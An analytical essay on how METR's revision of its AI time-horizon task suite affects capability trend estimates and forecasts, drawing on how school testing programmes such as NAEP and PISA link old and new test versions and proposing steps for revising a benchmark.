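METR's forecasts often use a horizon of one working month as a milestone. The table shows when models would reach it according to the January figures, if each trend continued in a straight line from Claude Opus 4.5.

| Trend used | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | August 2028 | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | March 2028 | September 2027 |
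| Since 2024 | June 2027 | February 2027 |

The revision brings the date forward by one to six months. The choice of starting year matters more. On the old suite, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 brings the date forward by 14 months.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, cited the switch to TH1.1 in an update to its timelines. But a faster doubling time is only one input to its model. Another is how much easier or harder later doublings are than earlier ones, and the revision provides very little evidence about that. METR pointed out in its January note on the limits of time horizons that changing this input alone could move the arrival of a fully automated AI coder from 2028 to 2050.

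The LessWrong post that announced tenfold annual growth also forecast a slowdown in 2026 and a return to seven-month doublings in 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. It estimated that if the fast pace instead continued through 2027, models in early 2028 would have time horizons of about six months.

The earlier reanalysis of the TH1.1 data shows how much freedom forecasters have in choosing a trend shape. Of the four shapes it fitted, three eventually reach a one-month horizon, while the fourth levels off and almost never does. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably rule out some of these shapes. When the reanalysis added the older models, the four shapes still fit about equally well, although the data had a visible kink that smooth curves fit poorly. However, adding those models required joining TH1 estimates to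 TH1.1 estimates, which can itself produce a kink.

Witkin objects to using the chart for forecasts at all. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify in the original suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. If newer models have seen more of this material in training, the trend is too steep. METR later ran a test without public tasks, and the results are fairly reassuring except for Claude Opus 4.6. Witkin also notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That is a strong objection to treating horizons as a measure of real software work, but a low success rate doesn't by itself change the trend's slope.

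In METR's January note, written before the new suite came out, the author had already conceded several of these points. He stood by the slope of the long-run trend but not by any one model's horizon. He argued that even errors related to task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

That defence works better for the long run than for a break, because a smaller error can create an apparent acceleration over a shorter period. A factor of 10,000 is 13 doublings, so if the human times at one end are wrong by a factor of two, growth over the whole range is off by about 8%. GPT-4 0314 and Opus 4.5 are only 6.5 doublings apart on the new suite, so the same mistake would put growth between them off by 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are 2.4 doublings apart, and growth between them would be off by about 40%.

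### Does capability have a scale with equal steps?

A claim that progress has accelerated also depends on something more basic, a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. Gregory Lewis, who wrote his critique as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI capability has no such scale, unlike temperature, where going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30.

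The ECI derives the distances between scores from the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, differing only in difficulty and steepness. Lewis sees no good reason why the curves for chess, science and coding tests should all have the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are.

Time horizons have a real unit, but minutes don't measure capability in equal steps either. If they did, the rise from Opus 4.5's five hours to Opus 4.6's twelve would be a bigger advance than everything that came before. Measuring progress in doublings avoids this conclusion, but that scale is also a choice. Lewis finds that each doubling corresponds to solving about 6% more of METR's suite, and suggests that the time humans need rises exponentially as tasks get harder.

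Lewis also gives a specific reason to doubt the acceleration of 2024. Many of the benchmarks published since then test reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite has a similar transition, from the very short SWAA tasks to HCAST. Models reach it when they solve about a quarter of the suite, and he finds that growth speeds up at about that point. If the later tests exaggerate differences between reasoning models, the ECI and METR's horizons could share a measurement error, in which case their agreement wouldn't confirm the acceleration. WeirdML V2, which shows no acceleration, is a single benchmark without such a transition.

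Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. In reply to a commenter, he guessed that the acceleration would remain under a different choice of curve, and would shrink only mildly if each model were scored only on benchmarks older than itself. I think this is a significant concession, because if he is right, the change in benchmarks could explain only a small part of the acceleration.

Some claims hold even if equal steps on a benchmark's scale don't represent equal gains in capability. Stretching or compressing parts of the scale doesn't change the order of the models or the date on which a developer first reached a given level. Claims about a stated unit don't depend on equal steps either. For example, "Horizons on METR's tasks doubled faster after 2024" can be true even if nobody knows how much capability a doubling represents.

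Changing a benchmark's scale is less likely to remove a sudden break in a trend than a gradual one. Smoothly stretching the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a given date by the same factor, so a sudden doubling in pace remains a doubling. Removing it requires a kink in the scale at the capability level reached on that date, which is what Lewis proposes. A smooth stretch can, however, turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. Epoch's results don't show whether the 2024 break was sudden or gradual, since the possible break dates span 17 months and smooth curves predict almost as well as models with a sudden break.

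Comparing developers is one way to test Lewis's explanation. If the kink comes from the scale, each developer's trend should bend at the same score, even if some developers reach that score a year later than others. If progress itself sped up in 2024, the trends should bend at about the same time but at different scores. The test would be imperfect, because a developer's trend would also bend late if the developer was late to adopt reasoning training.

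## How can a test be changed without breaking its series?

School testing programmes have dealt with this problem for decades. They have to replace questions that leak or go out of date, but governments still want to know whether pupils read better than pupils did in 1980. The usual solution is linking, which uses questions or test takers common to two versions of a test to put their scores on one scale.

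### How linking works

Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, describes two ways to collect data for comparing the old and new versions of a test. One is to assign students at random to one version or the other. The two groups are then equally able on average, so a gap in their average scores can be attributed to the tests. The other is to give both versions to the same students, although fatigue or practice from the first test may affect their scores on the second.

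The other way is to include a set of old questions, called common items or anchors, in the new test. The set has to represent the content of the whole test, and its questions have to appear in the same context each time.

When two versions of a test share items, statisticians can fit both versions together, giving each shared item a single difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index works this way. The drawback is that old scores change whenever new results arrive. Statisticians can also hold the old item difficulties fixed and estimate only the new ones. This leaves the old scores unchanged, but any error in the old difficulties carries over into the new scale. A third option is to fit each version separately and then compare the shared items' difficulties on the two scales.

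Suppose two task suites share 20 tasks, and these come out 0.3 doublings harder on the new scale, on average. Subtracting 0.3 from every new score lines up the scales. But the 20 tasks won't all have shifted by exactly 0.3. If their shifts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the average shift is uncertain by 0.9/√20, or 0.2 doublings. This is the link error, and it belongs in any comparison across versions:

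standard error of a change = √(old error² + new error² + link error²)

The formula treats the three errors as independent. Testing more people or running a model more times reduces the first two errors but not the link error, which depends on the number of shared tasks and how consistently they behave. Comparisons within one version don't need to include the link error.

Kolen distinguishes this kind of link from equating, which requires both versions to be built to the same detailed specification. If the new version covers different content, the link is weaker and depends on stronger assumptions.

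### An implausible fall in reading

The best-known failure comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American students. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that between 1984 and 1986, reading scores fell substantially at ages 9 and 17 but rose slightly at age 13. Test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988).

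NAEP's staff ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control as the cause of the 1986 decline in reading scores. They suspected their changes to the assessment, but couldn't estimate the effect from the data they had. An outside panel found that the 1986 test was given 22 days earlier than the 1984 test and asked more background questions. It thought these changes might have hurt weaker readers most, since the spread of scores had also widened. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that one panel member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, instead believed the decline was real and blamed it partly on a move away from phonics.

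In 1988, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to students to check whether reading had really declined as much as the 1986 results suggested. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). They concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and recovered by 1988, according to Rothman's summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). The much larger apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context.

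Chall was right that there had been a decline, but most of the drop NAEP first measured was not a decline in reading. NAEP had reused its old questions, so the case also shows that common questions alone are not enough to link two versions of a test. The same problem arises in AI testing when a task's text stays the same but the scaffold around it changes.

NAEP never restored the 1986 results to the trend. The series for 17-year-olds published by NCES, the US government's education statistics centre, goes straight from 289 points in 1984 to 290 in 1988.

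### Running both versions in the same year

When NAEP next made large changes to its long-term reading test, in 2004, it ran the old and revised formats side by side. NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* explains that the revised format included more students because it offered accommodations to students with disabilities and English learners for the first time.

The table shows average reading scores from NCES. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded scores. "Joined" subtracts the 1999 score from the 2008 score, ignoring the change of format. "Chained" adds the change up to 2004 on the old format to the change after 2004 on the revised one.

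| Age | 1999 | 2004, old | 2004, revised | 2008 | Joined | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 212 | 219 | 216 | 220 | +8 | +11 |
| 13 | 259 | 259 | 257 | 260 | +1 | +3 |
| 17 | 288 | 285 | 283 | 286 | −2 | 0 |

For 17-year-olds, the joined series shows a small decline and the chained one shows none. The chained figure is the better estimate of change because each of its two steps compares students who took the same format. It can be calculated only because both formats were used in 2004, and it assumes that students under the old rules would have improved as much after 2004 as the broader group did.

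### What PISA did in 2015

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. In 2015 it made three changes at once: it switched the main form of testing from paper to computer, adopted a more flexible statistical model, and stopped counting questions left unanswered at the end of a test as wrong. Average science scores in the participating OECD countries fell by eight points between 2012 and 2015, which raised the question of how much of the fall came from these changes.

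Under the third change, questions that a student doesn't reach no longer count as wrong. A student who reaches 24 of 30 questions and answers 18 correctly would score 60% (18 out of 30) under the old rule and 75% (18 out of 24) under the new one. Countries where many students run out of time would gain most, so subtracting the same number from every country's score can't undo the change.

The OECD chose not to replace its past results with estimates from the new methods. It put the uncertainty about the changes into the link error, which it includes when testing whether a trend is statistically significant.

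The effect can be very large, because PISA's samples are big and its other errors are small. Suppose an international average has a sampling error of half a point in each year. An eight-point fall then has a 95% margin of 1.4 points either way and looks beyond doubt. Adding a link error of four points widens the margin to eight points, so the fall is barely distinguishable from zero. Leaving old results alone also keeps published figures from changing repeatedly. But if the new methods lower scores everywhere, a wider margin is only a warning to readers and doesn't remove the shift.

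### Linking METR's two suites

Both of METR's suites measure horizons in human minutes, but a given number of minutes doesn't represent quite the same difficulty for models on one suite as on the other. Seven models have published horizons on both suites, so they can serve as common test takers.

METR's announcement doesn't include a link of this kind, so the following is arithmetic on METR's table. Regressing the logarithm of the new horizon on the logarithm of the old one gives a slope of 1.26 and this line:

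new horizon = 58 minutes × (old horizon / 58 minutes)^1.26

The two suites give the same horizon at 58 minutes. The line lowers old horizons shorter than that and raises longer ones, so 15 minutes becomes 10.5 minutes and four hours becomes nearly six.

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Line's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 2.9 min |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 5.1 min |
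| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 55 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | 95 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 106 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 173 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 439 min |

A slope above 1 means the revision increased the distances between models. Two models that were four doublings apart on the old suite are about five apart on the new one. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 1.08 to 1.45 for the slope. This interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the seven shifts as independent even though the models attempted the same tasks.

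The line is also less informative than it looks, because the models form two groups, with none between 8.5 and 56 minutes. For the five models from 2025 alone, the slope is 1.03, and their horizons rose by an average of 23%. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by an average of 48%. A step between the groups would describe the data about as well as a steady stretch. With a step, the suites could agree anywhere in that gap, so the 58-minute crossing point shouldn't be taken literally.

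Even inside the range of the data, the link between old and new horizons is imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an old horizon of 122 minutes and no published new one. The line predicts a new horizon of 148 minutes, with a 95% range of 71 to 306. That range is too wide to show whether Sonnet 4.5 would have been ahead of GPT-5, which has a new horizon of 214 minutes.

### Why not extend the line to GPT-2?

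METR's stitched series needs values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which could be estimated from the line. For GPT-2, the line would convert an old horizon of about two seconds to 0.28 seconds. No task in either suite is short enough to test this estimate, since the shortest takes a person one second.

The formula's 95% range for GPT-2 is 0.06 to 1.3 seconds, which rules out the old value of two seconds only if the line stays straight below five minutes. The range accounts for scatter around the line and error in its slope, but not for a bend below five minutes, because there are no models there to fit one to.

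There is good reason to expect a bend, because the added tasks all take people at least about a minute and would hardly change the horizon of a model that can only do much shorter ones. With the usual slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, a model with a two-second horizon has about a 5% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 2% chance of completing a four-minute one. Its horizon depends instead on the very short SWAA tasks, and both suites have 66 of them.

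Keeping GPT-2's old value therefore seems safer, though it assumes that the two scales agree at two seconds. That assumption is harder to justify for GPT-3.5, the strongest of the three, because minute-long tasks are more informative about its ability. If the scales agree at two seconds but differ by a factor of two at five minutes, the stitched series will omit part of the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

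The implied doubling time from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 is about 187 days if GPT-2 keeps its old value and about 154 days if it is given a new one from the line.

NAEP had similar problems with its earliest tests. Haertel (2016) explains in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that NAEP's new mathematics scale reached back only to the 1977–78 test. Statisticians extended it to 1972–73 using questions asked in both years. They could not link the 1969–70 writing test to the next one, in 1984, so they started the published writing trend in 1984.

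METR could likewise start its main TH1.1 trend in 2023 and show the older models separately. Kolen also warns that, even with a precise link, differences between two tests may depend on when they are measured, and that the only way to find out is to repeat the linking study in several years.

### What is different about testing AI?

Linking two versions of a test is in one respect much easier with AI models than with schoolchildren. Comparing nine-year-olds in 1984 and 1988 means testing different children and hoping the samples match. METR can run the same model on both suites, as long as the model remains available unchanged. The first run doesn't affect the second through fatigue or memory, and repeated runs show how much the model's results vary by chance.

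Old models can be run on a revised test only while they are still available. METR's runs of GPT-4 0314 on the new tasks are probably its most valuable evidence for the 2023 end of the trend, but nobody can repeat them now that the model has been withdrawn.

Scaffolds can also make it hard to link two versions of a test, because old models may not work with new software and new models may do badly with old prompts. If each version requires a different scaffold, the link reflects differences between the scaffolds as well as between the tasks.

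An anchor can also become easier without a matching improvement in general ability. Kolen, citing work by Rebecca Zwick, describes a question about acid rain in NAEP's science tests that became easier between 1978 and 1988, probably because the subject was in the news. Science knowledge in general hadn't improved to match. Leaked tasks in AI tests also become easier for models that trained on them, sometimes suddenly. Using a leaked task as an anchor is worse than simply scoring it. If newer models find the anchor easier because they have seen the answer, the link overestimates the difficulty of the rest of the new suite and raises those models' scores on every task.

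NAEP checks whether each old question has become much easier or harder and drops those that have. This works well if only a few of these anchor questions have changed. If most have leaked, the sound ones appear to be the ones that changed. Keeping anchors secret is a better defence, but maintainers lose any anchor they publish as an example. NAEP released roughly half its early reading and mathematics questions after the first tests, and Haertel says the shrinking supply of secret questions became a major reason for NAEP's 1980s redesign.

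Finally, rapid progress makes anchors too easy. METR's two suites share 102 unchanged tasks. If none of the 66 SWAA tasks changed, only 36 of those 102 take more than half a minute, and a model like Claude Opus 4.6 passes most of those 36. Tasks that easy contribute almost nothing to the estimate of its horizon. A long series therefore needs a chain of links, each using tasks that are informative for the models of its time. Errors build up slowly along the chain. Four links with independent errors of 0.2 doublings each give a combined error of 0.4 doublings.

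### A procedure for revising a suite

The school cases and METR's experience suggest six steps. METR took some of them in January 2026.

1. Define the task population first, including the kinds of work, their lengths and the share of each. METR added its tasks without rigid criteria.
2. Keep a common core with tasks of every length, and keep most of it secret. METR left 102 tasks unchanged, which is a large core, but its announcement didn't report results on them separately.
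3. Run old and new models on both versions, beginning with any model that is about to be withdrawn. METR did this for part of its list.
4. Change one thing at a time, or test the combinations. METR changed its tasks and software together, but tested the combinations on three models.
5. Publish both series with version labels. METR did this and also released the data.
6. Report a link error for every comparison across versions. METR didn't.

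For the last step, maintainers could repeatedly resample both the shared task families and the models, recompute the link each time, and report how much it varies. Resampling only the tasks would not show whether the link depends on which models are available, as METR's line does.

The second step would also help with withdrawn models, which no one can run any more. METR still has their old runs, so it could fit all 33 models on the 102 unchanged tasks alone. The horizons of the newest models would be very uncertain, but the estimates for 2019 to 2023 would come from one fixed set of tasks.

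After the 1986 failure, NAEP's analysts recommended using new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Even a six-month wait would be long for METR, since horizons grow by about 1.4 doublings in that time at the TH1.1 rate. But AI testers can avoid most of the wait by running last year's models on a new task today to see whether it behaves like the old tasks.

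### When should a flawed test stay as it is?

The final NAEP report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". NAEP followed this advice by keeping a separate long-term test with the same questions and procedures, while its main test changed with the curriculum.

Keeping a test fixed can preserve its series for years but eventually end it, as happened with NAEP's long-term trend science test. Stedman (2009), in *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*, notes that the test began before DNA testing and the Hubble Space Telescope. NAEP last ran it in 1999. According to Haertel, its content was badly out of date and it was unclear how to write comparable replacements.

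A fixed test can also miss real progress. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) notes that students may improve at things the old test doesn't include, while a new test built around those things may emphasise their progress. For example, NAEP's main test showed larger relative gains in high school writing than its long-term test did. Both results could be right, since the tests measure different things. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) warns that two programmes with similar but not identical trends can confuse people, and running both costs more.

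Kolen favours further study of a compromise in which NAEP keeps the separate trend test but replaces a few questions at a time. This allows proper equating, provided that the old and new questions follow the same specification. It can't accommodate a large change in what the test measures, such as METR's move towards open-ended tasks. A change of that size needs a new series and a period of overlap with the old one.

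The balance is different for AI because capabilities change much faster than students' scores. Average reading scores for 17-year-olds stayed between 283 and 290 points from 1971 to 2008, so a two-point shift between formats is a serious problem. The models METR tested typically fall about 0.37 doublings from the line relating results on its suites, or roughly seven weeks of progress at the TH1.1 rate. An error of this size matters little over two years, but it can reverse the apparent order of two models released a month apart.

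For a multi-year trend, replacing a saturated suite is therefore worth a moderate link error. When to make a smaller repair depends on which models the fault affects. If it changes all horizons by about the same percentage, the doubling time is already right, and METR could note the fault and fix it in the next planned revision. If it mainly affects the newest models, as reward hacking can, waiting would leave the recent trend wrong, so it is better to make the repair promptly and publish the scores from before and after it.
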